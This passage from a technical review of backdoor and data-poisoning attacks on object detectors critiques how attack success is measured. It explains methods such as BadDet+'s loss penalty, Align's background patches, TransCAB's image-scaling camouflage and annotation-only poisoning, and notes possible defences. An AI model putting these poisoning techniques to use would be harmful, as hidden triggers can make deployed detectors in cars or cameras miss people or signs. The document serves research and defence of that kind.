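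BadDet may have done worse in the re-run because it poisoned fewer objects per image and usually used a smaller trigger. Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object outside the target class in a poisoned training image, while Dunnett and colleagues poisoned one object per image. Dunnett and colleagues' trigger was a blue square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and at most 24 pixels across, compared with 29 pixels in the 2022 experiments.

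TDR also depends on the confidence cut-off, which Dunnett and colleagues do not state. If the triggered car's boxes are labelled "person 0.95" and "car 0.08", the car counts as detected at a cut-off of 0.05 and as lost at 0.5. One of their results suggests a low cut-off. In a test on traffic signs, an older disappearance attack had an ASR of 0.00% against Faster R-CNN, so the detector found every triggered sign. That would be surprising at a cut-off of 0.5 for a detector with an mAP of about 50. If the cut-off was low, some of the surviving "correct" boxes had confidence scores too low to be shown to a user with a stricter setting.

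### A fall in mAP does not mean that objects vanished

For disappearance attacks, the main case is the untargeted backdoor attack (UBA) of Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*. The BadDet version hides one chosen class, while UBA is meant to hide any object that carries the trigger. It uses data poisoning only. The attacker puts a white patch at the centre of randomly chosen objects, covering 1% of each box, and changes the annotation from

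(centre x, centre y, width, height, class) to (centre x, centre y, 0, 0, class)

The object is still in the annotations, with its class and position, but its box has no area. Luo and colleagues count on people mistaking the missing box for an ordinary annotation error, since annotators often miss objects in crowded images.

One study poisoned 5% of COCO and reported only average precision. On images in which every object carried the patch, the backdoored Faster R-CNN scored 10.6, while one trained on clean data scored 35.2. Two other detectors scored 7.7 and 13.5 when backdoored, compared with 35.7 and 39.2 when trained on clean data. The comparison with clean-trained detectors was a good control because it showed that the patch was not simply covering the objects. On clean images, the backdoor lowered mAP by a point or less. The study also included a physical test with a printed patch stuck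 on scissors and a mobile phone, but it showed only example pictures and gave no success rate.

A drop in average precision does not show how many objects disappeared. The evaluator goes through the boxes in order of confidence, and a wrong box lowers the precision at every correct box ranked below it. Suppose a test set contains one dog and the detector finds it with a confidence of 0.6. Average precision for "dog" is 1. If the trigger adds a second "dog" box in the wrong place with a confidence of 0.9, the detector still finds the dog, but precision is only 1/2 when the evaluator reaches the correct box, and average precision drops to 0.5. With three such wrong boxes, it drops to 0.25.

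Imprecise boxes also lower the score. COCO's main mAP averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.92 passes nine of them and a box with an IoU of 0.62 passes three, although most users would say both boxes found the object.

Dunnett and colleagues found phantom and duplicate boxes in the output of UBA detectors, and think the zero-size training boxes are the likely cause. They then measured these detectors' per-object ASR and their mAP on triggered images. For disappearance, their ASR is the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer finds under the correct class at an IoU of 0.5.

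| Detector | UBA: mAP on triggered images | UBA: ASR (%) | BadDet+: mAP on triggered images | BadDet+: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.4 | 0.07 | 98.5 |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.7 | 0.26 | 97.0 |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.9 | 0.86 | 97.6 |

UBA left all three detectors with very low mAP, but FCOS still detected 71% of the triggered objects under their correct class. The low mAP coincided with real suppression of triggered objects only on DINO.

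Part of the gap may come from the test images. The mAP test puts a trigger on every object at once. For ASR, Dunnett and colleagues make a separate copy of the image for each object and trigger only that object, so an image with five cars becomes five test cases. Triggers on neighbouring objects could therefore disturb one another only in the mAP test.

Their UBA also differs slightly from the one Luo and colleagues described. They give its original poisoning rate as 25%, whereas Luo and colleagues report 5%. Their Faster R-CNN lost almost half its clean mAP, falling from 37.0 to 20.4, whereas Luo and colleagues report a loss of half a point. A higher poisoning rate should favour the attack, though, so the low ASR is more notable.

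The per-object ASR also has a flaw, because it measures only whether the correct class is missing. If a trigger makes the detector label a bear as a dog, the bear counts as having disappeared, although the detector still reports an animal there and a car would still brake for it. That attack fails under the stricter standard in the same group's later paper, which requires every class score to fall below the cut-off.

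### How the BadDet+ penalty works

Dunnett and colleagues built BadDet+ to remove the correct box. The attacker poisons the data as in BadDet, relabelling the triggered object or deleting its annotation, and also controls training, which allows an extra term in the loss:

penalty = Σ −log[ 1 − σ(z − τ) ]

total loss = ordinary detection loss + λ × penalty

The sum covers only pairs of a triggered object and a predicted box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU. In each pair, z is the box's raw score for the object's true class, before the detector converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is the value above which z counts as too high. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps the difference between z and τ to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary training loss.

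When z is three units below τ, σ is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is 0.69 at τ and 3.05 three units above it. Its slope with respect to z is σ, which is close to 1 for a confident correct answer and close to 0 for an unconfident one. The term is called a log-barrier because its logarithm makes the penalty grow without limit as σ approaches 1.

The penalty does not depend on the attacker's target class. It only suppresses the true class. The ordinary loss, computed on the poisoned annotations, determines what the detector learns to predict instead, which is "person" if the object is annotated as "person" and background if it has no annotation.

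Faster R-CNN needs a modified version because its class probabilities sum to 1, so each depends on the scores of all the classes. A raw "car" score of 5 gives a low probability if "person" scores 8. Dunnett and colleagues replace z with the true class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' scores. With "car" at 5, "person" at 8 and background at 1, the result is 5 − 8.0 = −3.0. Applying σ to this gives the probability that the detector assigns to "car", 0.05.

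They also argue theoretically that the penalty leaves clean predictions unchanged to a first approximation, assuming that the features the network uses for the trigger are unrelated to those it uses for real objects. The measurements fit this only loosely. On COCO, FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost about one point of clean mAP, but DINO lost about six, falling from 50.4 to about 44.5. DINO also lost 4.3 points under plain BadDet, so much of the drop probably comes from the poisoned data themselves.

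### Disappearance on COCO, and traffic signs on screen and in the street

The table gives per-object ASR for disappearance on COCO, in percent.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| UBA | 28.7 | 44.4 | 97.9 |
| UBA with the annotation deleted | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 |
| Align | 33.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 |
| Align trained on triggers of random size | 55.2 | 61.9 | 79.9 |

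The third row tests the obvious fix for UBA, deleting the box instead of shrinking it to zero size. On Faster R-CNN this restored clean mAP to 36.6, but the attack still hid only 40% of objects. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the low rate to dilution. A detector trains on a huge number of background predictions, so the few that belong to a triggered pedestrian contribute very little to the loss.

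Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) reported in *Attacking by Aligning* that Align, an attack that leaves annotations untouched, had an ASR above 92% on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%. They used a trigger of fixed size. Dunnett and colleagues got 51–62% with a fixed-size trigger, and the 32–38% in the table when they scaled the trigger to the object.

For traffic signs, they trained detectors on street photographs from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), with digitally added triggers. They tested the detectors on unseen MTSD images and on the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which contains photographs of signs with real triggers attached. The ranges below are again bounds on the share of signs actually relabelled, calculated from the reported ASR and TDR for triggers in fixed positions.

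| Detector | BadDet, digital (%) | BadDet+, digital (%) | BadDet, physical (%) | BadDet+, physical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59–66 | 90–93 | 0–19 | 41–56 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10–14 | 94–96 | 0–1 | 63–73 |
| DINO | 88–94 | 94–96 | 58–78 | 63–81 |
| YOLOv5 | 93–97 | 84–92 | 60–78 | 37–68 |

The physical result for BadDet on Faster R-CNN shows how misleading ASR can be. The detector reported the target class on 94.1% of the triggered signs, but it also reported the correct class on 99.0% of them. A driver-assistance system would have received two contradictory boxes for nearly every sign, which is a real fault, but not the same as misreading the sign.

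BadDet+ was also less effective in physical tests. Its relabelling rate on Faster R-CNN fell from about 95% to between 63% and 73%, and its disappearance ASR fell from 93–98% on MTSD to 60–85% on PTSD, depending on the detector. Morph, an attack designed for physical triggers, did worse than BadDet+ on almost every measure in the same tests.

Placing triggers at random points inside the sign, in both training and testing, also raised TDR from 34% to 67% for BadDet on FCOS and from 7% to 17% for BadDet+.

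Dunnett and colleagues then fine-tuned the backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the MTSD training set. The disappearance version of BadDet+ kept an attack success rate above 40% in most configurations. For relabelling, plain BadDet generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+.

### Would more poisoning repair the older attacks?

The first comparison is uneven because BadDet+ poisons half of the training images, while the older attacks ran at the rates used in their original papers. Dunnett and colleagues therefore repeated the sign experiments at a range of poisoning rates, up to 100%. The definition of the rate depends on the attack. For BadDet and BadDet+, 100% means that every image with a large enough object has one triggered object. For UBA, it means that every large enough object has a trigger.

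Raising the poisoning rate made UBA hide more signs, but clean mAP dropped sharply, and UBA did not match the ASR of BadDet+ at any rate. Morph's results hardly changed. With BadDet, duplicate boxes became rarer on DINO and YOLOv5 as the rate rose. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, some triggered signs kept their correct box even at 100%.

From this, Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. The evidence supports that conclusion, but their own DINO results contradict a stronger claim in their appendix, that disappearance attacks need control of training to work. On MTSD with fixed triggers, just deleting the annotations gave DINO an ASR of 94.4%, against 97.8% for BadDet+, and clean mAP was higher (56.3 against 53.2).

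The conclusion is also limited in scope. They did not re-run the original single-class disappearance attack, for which Chan and colleagues reported rates of 55–80%. They infer from UBA that an untargeted version would be weak. They also left out object generation because existing attacks already do it well.

YOLOv5 is the clearest case against the extra penalty. Plain BadDet beat BadDet+ there on both ASR and TDR, digitally and physically, even though Dunnett and colleagues had given the penalty a far smaller weight for this detector. They offer two reasons:

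- YOLOv5 uses ordinary cross-entropy for each class, which already punishes a lingering correct label. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of predictions that are nearly right. If the label says "person" and the car score is still 0.3, cross-entropy charges 0.36 for it and the usual focal loss about a tenth as much.
- YOLOv5 and DINO match one prediction to each object in training, so the whole correction lands on a single box. FCOS and Faster R-CNN spread it over several overlapping boxes.

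The first reason is plausible, but the second is doubtful because YOLOv5 normally assigns several predictions to one object. The second reason also doesn't explain the COCO results, where DINO kept the correct box on 58% of triggered objects under BadDet and Faster R-CNN on only 45%.

The comparison supports different conclusions for different attackers. An attacker who publishes a finished detector can probably make it lose the true label, whether it is FCOS, Faster R-CNN or DINO. An attacker who can only add images to a public data set doesn't control which architecture the victim chooses, and the results vary greatly with that choice.

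### Measures that fit the goal

*ODPure*, from September 2026, still uses the 2022 definition of ASR together with mAP at an IoU of 0.5. Papers also calculate ASR differently. *DETOUR* reports a mean ASR over 144 trigger positions across the image, so an attack that works only where the trigger was placed in training gets a very low score. *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack triggered by the relationships between objects, calculates ASR by counting video frames.

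A sound evaluation starts from what the attacker wanted to happen to a particular object:

| Goal | What to count | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Objects with a target-class box and no correct-class box | ASR and TDR separately |
| Disappearance | Objects with no box of any class over them | The share a clean detector misses on the same triggered images |
| Generation | Triggers with a target-class box on them | The share on which a clean detector reports the same box |
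| Scene-level disruption | mAP on triggered images | mAP of a clean detector on the same images, and processing time |

For relabelling, ASR and TDR together only bound the share of objects that meet both conditions for success, and the bounds are wide when both metrics have middling values. For BadDet+ on physical signs with YOLOv5, the bounds are 37% and 68%. Counting the objects that meet both conditions would give the exact share without an extra experiment. mAP is a fair measure of success only for scene-level attacks, which aim to cause both phantom boxes and lost boxes, so the mAP cut-offs that Wang and colleagues used to select scene-level backdoored models are reasonable.

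The clean-detector control takes little work and is easily forgotten. Chan and colleagues ran it for disappearance attacks, but Dunnett and colleagues give no such baseline for ASR or TDR, so some of the objects they count as lost may be ones that a clean detector would also have missed. This hardly matters when ASR is near 97%, but such objects could account for a good part of the weaker attacks' scores.

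Every evaluation should also state the confidence cut-off and the IoU threshold. The cut-off is the bigger concern, because Dunnett and colleagues found that ASR and TDR for BadDet+ barely changed at IoU thresholds up to 0.8. Evaluations should vary the trigger's size and position, and state whether the poisoning rate is a share of images or of objects. They should report clean mAP because a detector that performs visibly worse may never be deployed.

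*CIS-BA* adds a measure that most papers omit, the false trigger rate, which is the share of frames without the trigger in which the backdoor fires. This matters when the trigger is an ordinary object or arrangement, because those occur by accident more often than a blue square does, and a backdoor that fires on the wrong ones is easier to notice.

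## Detector attacks that edit only the images or only the annotations

Clean-label attacks on classifiers are usually weaker than dirty-label ones. A detector's annotations give an attacker more to manipulate than class labels do, because they show where every object is and, by omission, where there is none.

Attackers who can change both the images and the annotations have the easiest task. Chan and colleagues add triggers and then relabel or delete boxes, and Luo and colleagues shrink the boxes to zero size. Other attackers can change only one of the two, for example because they supply photographs that somebody else annotates. The table shows how an attacker limited to images, or to annotations, could try to make objects disappear in the earlier street scene.

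| What the attacker edits | Change to the street scene | What a person checking the data could see |
|---|---|---|
| Images and annotations | A trigger on a pedestrian, whose box is deleted | A patch and a missing box |
| Images only | Triggers on the empty road, with all three boxes unchanged | Patches, but every box is correct |
| Annotations only | One object's box is deleted because of what else is in the picture | A missing box in a genuine photograph |
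| Neither | None, but the attacker chooses which photographs to contribute | A genuine photograph with correct boxes |

### Unlabelled background is also a label

Annotators draw boxes around objects and leave the rest of the photograph unmarked. Training treats the unmarked area as examples of "no object". In the street scene, the three boxes cover 58,800 of 307,200 pixels, so about 81% of the photograph has this implicit label.

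Cheng and colleagues introduced the Align attack in *Attacking by Aligning*. It uses the implicit label to hide objects. The attacker pastes copies of a trigger, a small patch of random noise, into the background of training photographs, away from every annotated box. The annotations stay correct because there is no object where the patches are.

The original YOLO loss shows why this works. Each candidate box has a confidence C, which training pulls towards 0 on background and towards the box's IoU with the annotated box on an object:

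background box: loss = λ × (C − 0)²

object box: loss = (C − IoU)²

Here λ is a fixed weight. If a candidate box around a patch on the road has a confidence of 0.6, it adds 0.36λ to the loss, and training lowers the confidence. The detector learns to treat the patch as background. When the attacker later puts the patch on a car, the confidence of the boxes around it drops and the detector misses the car. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage learns the same association and stops proposing the region. The attacker does not have to pick a class to hide, because the detector treats the patch as background on any object.

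To make the detector invent objects, the attacker pastes the patch onto the centre of every training object of the target class. Those objects already have correct boxes, so training raises the detector's confidence around the patch and links the patch to that class. Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers as the target class, which meant altering only about 190 of COCO's 118,000 training photographs (0.16%).

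The table gives their original results. The figures in brackets are the ASR of a detector without a backdoor on the same triggered images.

| Detector | Images poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance ASR (%) | Generation ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5 (6.6) | 99.1 (0) |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9 (2.5) | 96.3 (0) |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0 (2.5) | 91.9 (0.4) |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7 (1.6) | 94.2 (0) |

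Clean mAP fell by less than one point in every case. The disappearance rates cover only objects that the same detector had found without the trigger and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger. The rates were far lower when Dunnett and colleagues re-tested the attack in 2026.

A poisoning rate of 100% does not fit the threat model, because someone who contributes only some of the photographs cannot alter all of them. The results for Faster R-CNN and DETR are therefore weak evidence about data poisoning in practice. The headline result at a 5% poisoning rate matches the YOLOv3 runs, in which the attack success rate (ASR) was 43.9% at a 1% poisoning rate.

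Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images barely works on classifiers. It works better on detectors, partly because every photograph in a detection data set contains plenty of correctly labelled background, whereas a classifier usually has no background class. In a generation attack, the trigger also has no real object to compete with.

The generation results may also depend partly on the choice of class. Cheng and colleagues tried hair dryers, toasters and scissors, but no common class. Poisoning every person in COCO would require altering a large share of the photographs, and the detector would rely far less on the patch to recognise a person.

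Align also has no direct way to make a detector change an object's label, because correct annotations never label a car as a person. A patch that the detector associates with people might make it detect a false person on the car, but the poisoned data would not train it to stop detecting the car.

Checking the boxes against the objects would reveal no errors in this data, but a person looking at the images would probably notice the patches. At five patches per image, poisoning 10% of COCO adds about 59,000 copies of the same pattern, so an automatic search for repeated textures could also find them.

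### A photograph that changes when software shrinks it

*TransCAB* (2022) describes an attack without a visible patch. The attacker prepares a photograph whose content changes when the training software shrinks it to fit the detector's input, as it does automatically with most photographs. A person checking the data normally looks at the full-size original.

This is possible because common shrinking methods calculate each new pixel from a few nearby ones. If the software shrinks a picture fivefold in each direction and uses four original pixels for each new one, it ignores 21 out of every 25. Small changes to the pixels that count can therefore alter the result while barely affecting the original. The attacker looks for the smallest such change:

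minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to max |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε

S is the large photograph the checker sees, Δ is the change to it, and "scale" is the method the software uses to shrink images. T is the small picture the attacker wants the detector to receive, and ε is the largest difference allowed at any pixel.

In the experiments, the trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The large photograph might show a person and a bicycle, both correctly annotated. The shrunken version also shows a second person, who is wearing the T-shirt. This person has no box, so training treats them as background. To have people labeled as dining tables instead, the attacker puts a correctly annotated dining table in the large photograph where the person will appear. After shrinking, the "dining table" box surrounds the person.

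The technique comes from attacks on classifiers. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) calls it the only clean-label method its researchers know of that does not depend on the victim's model. It is harder to use against detectors. A classifier's label applies to the whole picture, so any photograph of the target class could serve as the visible version, but a detector's annotations include positions, so the two versions have to show the same scene.

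The TransCAB team tested this by pairing unrelated photographs. Relabelling failed almost completely because the boxes no longer surrounded the person in the T-shirt. Clean accuracy also fell by about 3%. The disappearance attack still worked, but other people and objects such as bicycles also disappeared.

With matching scenes, the team needed to poison only 20 of 14,041 training photographs (0.14%). They tested YOLOv4 on 16 videos with 10,798 frames. Results varied widely with the choice of photographs, and two randomly chosen sets of 20 gave disappearance rates of 59% and 94%. Another set gave 95% on YOLOv4 but only 36% on CenterNet, a one-stage detector without anchors. Low poisoning rates can also work against classifiers. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an effective clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set.

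Relabelling was harder than disappearance on YOLOv4 and CenterNet, but succeeded about 93% of the time on Faster R-CNN with 20 images. The team attributes the difficulty to detectors training on far more background examples than object examples. A person without a box appears in many of the background examples, while a mislabelled person appears only in the scarcer object examples. Faster R-CNN samples the two kinds more evenly.

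Dunnett and colleagues used the same imbalance to argue the opposite, that a few missing boxes have little effect among so many background examples. Neither group isolated the effect of the imbalance. The two attacks also differ in other ways, including the trigger, which is a whole item of clothing in one and a small patch in the other.

TransCAB goes unnoticed only if people check the photographs before they are shrunk. At the size the detector receives, a checker can see a person without a box, or a person labelled as a table. The attacker must also know the input size and shrinking method in advance. The team reports that shrinking each photograph in two steps, through a random intermediate size, stops the attack, and says that an unusual input size would also stop it.

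They also tried to detect the altered photographs automatically, using 34 altered and 34 clean ones, and judged the results poor. At one threshold, the method missed 44% of the altered photographs but flagged none of the clean ones. That is still useful, because finding one altered photograph exposes the attack, and the method would flag about 11 if the data contained 20. The sample is small, though, and the team chose the threshold themselves, so the method may do worse on other data.

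### Ordinary objects as the trigger

Companies often pay outside firms to annotate their photographs. A dishonest annotator can change the boxes and labels but cannot add a trigger to the pictures. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead use a combination of objects that already occurs in the data as the trigger. In COCO they chose photographs that contain a person, a car and a traffic light, about 1.5% of the training set. To make the model miss traffic lights, the annotator deletes "traffic light" from the annotations of those photographs. The annotator can also add a label for an absent object, such as a truck, or relabel the car as a truck.

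The attacker still uses a false label here, but does not need to touch the images. Label-only attacks also exist for classifiers. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) studies them for cases such as crowd-sourced labels. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker falsifies the labels of selected photographs and then slightly changes the test images. Detectors give the attacker extra help because their annotations list every object in each photograph, and so also show which photographs already contain the trigger.

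Chen and colleagues tested multi-label classifiers, which list the classes present in a photograph without locating them. On COCO, their two backdoored models failed to report the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of triggered photographs, counting only those that a clean model got right. Shorter combinations of trigger objects worked better. Photographs with only some of the trigger objects keep their correct labels, and a longer combination has more of these counterexamples.

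Clean mAP on COCO fell by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, but mAP is averaged over 80 classes, so a 0.5-point drop could come from a 40-point drop on traffic lights alone. The trigger also occurs naturally in clean test photographs, so comparing per-class scores with a trusted model's may reveal the backdoor.

It is less certain that the same trick works on detectors. Chen and colleagues say that it carries over, but left the tests for later. The global misclassification attack can relabel objects with one trigger in the corner of the image. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) therefore went too far in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* when they argued that adding trigger objects cannot change how a detector classifies another object, because it classifies each one independently.

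*Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* gives some evidence that the clean-image attack works on detectors. The researchers tested seven attacks, including the disappearance version of this one, and made sure that each succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because they required that rate in advance, the result shows that the attack can work but not how easily.

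Lin and colleagues' own composite attack also uses combinations of ordinary objects, but in a particular arrangement. In their example, a person holding an umbrella overhead makes the detector report a traffic light. For classifiers, they had to create the combinations by cutting and pasting images. Detection data sets already had enough suitable photographs, including 836 in COCO, so they did not need to edit any. However, they controlled the training process, which an annotator would not.

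Their results for detectors are hard to compare with others because the column headed "attack success rate" gives mAP on triggered photographs, not the percentage of photographs on which the attack worked. The mAP was 0.72 on COCO, 0.68 on VOC and 0.54 on ILSVRC. Their reported overall success rate of 76.5% is the average of these three scores and four real success rates for classifiers.

Filters that look for strange patches cannot catch either attack, because the photographs are genuine. But a person comparing the annotations with the photographs could see that a traffic light has no box. Chen and colleagues argue that such errors look like ordinary annotation mistakes, which is true of a single photograph, but ordinary mistakes are not this regular. In their description of the attack, the annotator deletes the traffic light's box from every photograph that contains all three objects. The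 number of photographs annotated with all three in COCO would fall from roughly 1,200 to none, and a simple count of which classes occur together would reveal this.

### When the attacker edits nothing

Data sets contain accidental associations that can act like a trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to find them for classifiers. The method maps which objects occur together in an existing data set, picks a common one such as jeans as the trigger, and builds a new training set from photographs of the classes that occur with it. The attacker selects the photographs but doesn't have to add jeans to any of them.

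Detectors also learn similar associations from clean data. The supplementary material notes that about 90% of the balls in COCO are on sports fields, so a detector may rely on the field to recognise the ball. This weakness counts as a backdoor only if somebody created it on purpose, for example by choosing photographs that strengthen it. Someone checking the data would find nothing wrong with any single photograph or box. The only trace would be that two things often apart in real life almost always appear together across the data set.

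## Triggers for detectors: position, size, viewing angle and physical objects

In the BadNets experiment on digits, the trigger was a bright pixel that appeared in the same corner during both training and testing. An attacker who sticks a patch on a car, or walks past a camera in a particular T-shirt, has far less control over where the trigger appears in the image and how large it looks. Detectors often fail to respond to a trigger that appears in a different position or at a smaller size than in training.

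### Why a detector rarely receives the same trigger twice

Even a digitally pasted trigger can change in size or be cropped out before a detector classifies the object. Faster R-CNN's second stage rescales every candidate region to the same grid, 7 by 7 cells in the standard version. Chan and colleagues used a trigger 29 pixels wide for regional misclassification. It would span half the grid, or 3.5 cells, on a sign 58 pixels wide, but only 0.7 of a cell on a car 290 pixels wide. The candidate boxes also cut an object in slightly different places, so one may include a trigger on the car's corner while another leaves it out.

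Many detectors search for small objects in a fine grid of features and for large ones in a coarse grid. A patch on a nearby car and the same patch on a distant car can therefore pass through different parts of the network. DETR uses a single coarse grid. With its usual backbone, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A trigger of 10 by 10 pixels fills at most a tenth of a cell, and the network may fail to distinguish it from the surrounding pixels.

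The trigger also has to act on one object among several, which is harder when objects overlap. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) hides faint patterns inside the bounding boxes of chosen objects. If one pedestrian stands partly in front of another and the attacker deletes only the front one's annotation, part of the trigger also lies inside the second pedestrian's box, so the detector is trained both to ignore and to detect a person with the trigger. Shin avoided this conflict by adding triggers to every object that overlaps the first, then to every object that overlaps those, and so on. As a result, the detector never learns what to do when only one person in a tight crowd carries the trigger.

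The trigger's appearance in a camera image also depends on its distance, the viewing angle and the light, which change its apparent size, shape and colours. Movement blurs it. When a person is five times as far away, both they and a patch on their chest appear a fifth as wide.

### A trigger trained in one corner

*DETOUR* measured how much a trigger's position and size matter for DETR. It trained the detector on VOC images with a random-patterned square in the top-left corner and relabelled every object in those images as a person, which is the global misclassification attack. It then moved the square across the test images in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the attack success rate over the resulting 144 positions.

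The average was 3.6% for a trigger 10 pixels wide, 4.4% for 30 pixels and 4.1% for 40. An attack that worked 85% of the time at seven positions and never at the other 137 would also average about 4%. Some of that 4% may not come from the backdoor, since a clean detector might also mistake the same objects for people, and the team doesn't report how often that happens.

The attack worked more often close to the trained corner. In an area 80 pixels wide, the average success rate rose from 12.8% for the smallest trigger to 51.3% for a 50-pixel trigger. A large trigger probably does better because it still covers much of its original position after a small shift. A 50-pixel square that moves 20 pixels sideways still covers 60% of its original position, while a 10-pixel square covers none.

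The trigger does not have to line up exactly with DETR's grid. Very near the corner, ASR averaged about 83%, whether the trigger was moved in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels. The paper gives the width of this area as 80 pixels in the text but 30 in the caption. The 30-pixel width fits better with the average ASR of 51.3% over 80 pixels.

To measure the effect of size, the team trained with a 50-pixel trigger, then resized it at test time and kept it in the corner. They tried one patch that replaces the pixels underneath and one that adds its values to them.

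| Trigger width in the test | Patch that replaces pixels, ASR (%) | Patch that adds to pixels, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | below 10 | about 20 |
| 50 pixels, as in training | 87 | 76 |
| 100 pixels | about 70 | about 30 |

A patch in a real scene shrinks from 50 to 10 pixels when the camera is five times as far away.

### What varied training changes

The DETOUR attack varies the trigger's position, size and viewing angle during training. The attacker, who controls training, photographs a mug from several angles and pastes one of these views into each poisoned image at a random size and position. Because the mug's position and outline vary, the detector has to learn to recognise the mug itself. The poisoning rates were high, at 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

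The table compares the mug with a BadNets patch placed in one corner during training. Each value is the ASR averaged over positions across the whole image, with triggers 50 pixels wide.

| Goal | Patch trained in one corner (%) | Mug with varied training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel all objects as one class | 4.5 | 82.6 |
| Give each object the next class in the list | 7.3 | 79.1 |
| Hide one class | 9.7 | 99.4 |
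| Hide all objects | 16.2 | 90.6 |
| Invent objects of one class | 27.4 | 99.6 |
| Invent objects of any class | 58.3 | 96.9 |
| Mean | 20.5 | 91.4 |

Even the patch trained in one corner worked fairly often elsewhere when the goal was to make the detector report objects that weren't there. In that attack, the detector learns the trigger as if it were an object, and detectors have to recognise objects wherever they are. For the other goals, the detector has to learn to treat something else in the image differently when the trigger is present.

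The paper claims "36.62% better attack effectiveness" in the usual test and a gain of 70.81% across positions, but both figures are percentage points. In the usual test, the mug's ASR at the trained position was 94.16%, compared with a mean of 57.54% for three older attacks, a relative increase of 64%. Across positions, ASR more than quadrupled, from 20.54% to 91.35%.

The comparison behind the smaller gain is unfair because two of the three attacks, which were designed to spread a pattern over the whole image, lower the mean. They averaged about 26% and 52% when reduced to a 50-pixel corner, compared with 65% and 61% at full size. The third attack, BadNets, reached 94.37% at the trained position, slightly more than the mug. Varied training therefore made the attack far less dependent on position, but no stronger where the patch already worked.

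The larger gain is too big to be an accident, but the absolute rates need some caution:

- For relabelling, an image counts as a success if the detector gives a single object the target class. Chan and colleagues counted every object, and neither count shows whether the correct box is still there.
- The paper names COCO as the data set for these results, but the classes have VOC's names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike". The clean DETR also scores 53.75, more than the 50.4 that Dunnett and colleagues list for the newer DINO detector on COCO. The results probably come from VOC, which has 20 classes instead of 80.
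- The mug is a real object, but the team pasted photographs of it into the test images. This does not reproduce the light, blur and shadows of a mug on a real table.

Varied training reduced clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by at most 2.2 points for five of the six goals. For the sixth, inventing objects of any class, the drop was 7.8 points.

### Why BadDet found that position hardly mattered

In 2022, Chan and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the trigger's location does not influence the results. When they put triggers at random locations instead of a fixed one, ASR went from 88.2% to 88.3% for regional misclassification, from 67.3% to 67.8% for disappearance, and from 61.5% to 58.9% for global misclassification.

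Chan and colleagues randomised the trigger's location in both the training and test images, so their detector learned from the start that its position could vary. The first experiment in DETOUR moved the trigger only in the test images. For two of their three attacks, Chan and colleagues also kept the trigger inside the object's box, so it never moved far from the object it was supposed to affect. In global misclassification, where the trigger could land anywhere in the image, the attack success rate fell slightly.

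The two results are consistent given how the models were trained. Another DETOUR experiment falls between them. Alternating between two trigger positions in training raised the average ASR over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair. The trigger still rarely worked at positions far from both.

Varied training can also make the backdoor harder to learn, as it did for BadDet on FCOS in Dunnett and colleagues' traffic-sign tests.

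### From pasted patches to road signs and T-shirts

An attacker who uses a real object as a trigger must first deal with distance, which changes the object's apparent size. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 to miss people who carry a picture of a face, and scaled the picture to the size of each person. With 10% of annotated boxes poisoned, ASR on COCO was 85.9%, compared with 20.4% for their version of the BadDet attack, which used a trigger of constant size.

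Part of that gap may come from a weak baseline. Chan and colleagues reported 57.4% for disappearance attacks on COCO with YOLOv3, although they poisoned 20% of the images.

Qian and colleagues also trained a second detector on disturbed triggers. They searched for the disturbances that weakened the backdoor most, then trained the detector to miss people even when the trigger was disturbed in those ways. The table shows ASR, in percent, under simulated conditions.

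| Condition | Scaled trigger | Scaled trigger and disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Strongest random noise | 48.1 | 66.8 |
| Moderate motion blur (20) | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| Strong motion blur (50) | 21.2 | 34.1 |
| Heaviest rain | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Colour saturation cut to 80% | 55.4 | 67.8 |
| Colour saturation cut to 20% | 25.4 | 45.1 |

Lighting changes and strong blur did far more damage than rain, which covers only small parts of the trigger. The extra training helped in every disturbed case but could not recover a pattern that blur had erased. A change in colour saturation is a crude substitute for real lighting, which creates shadows and reflections.

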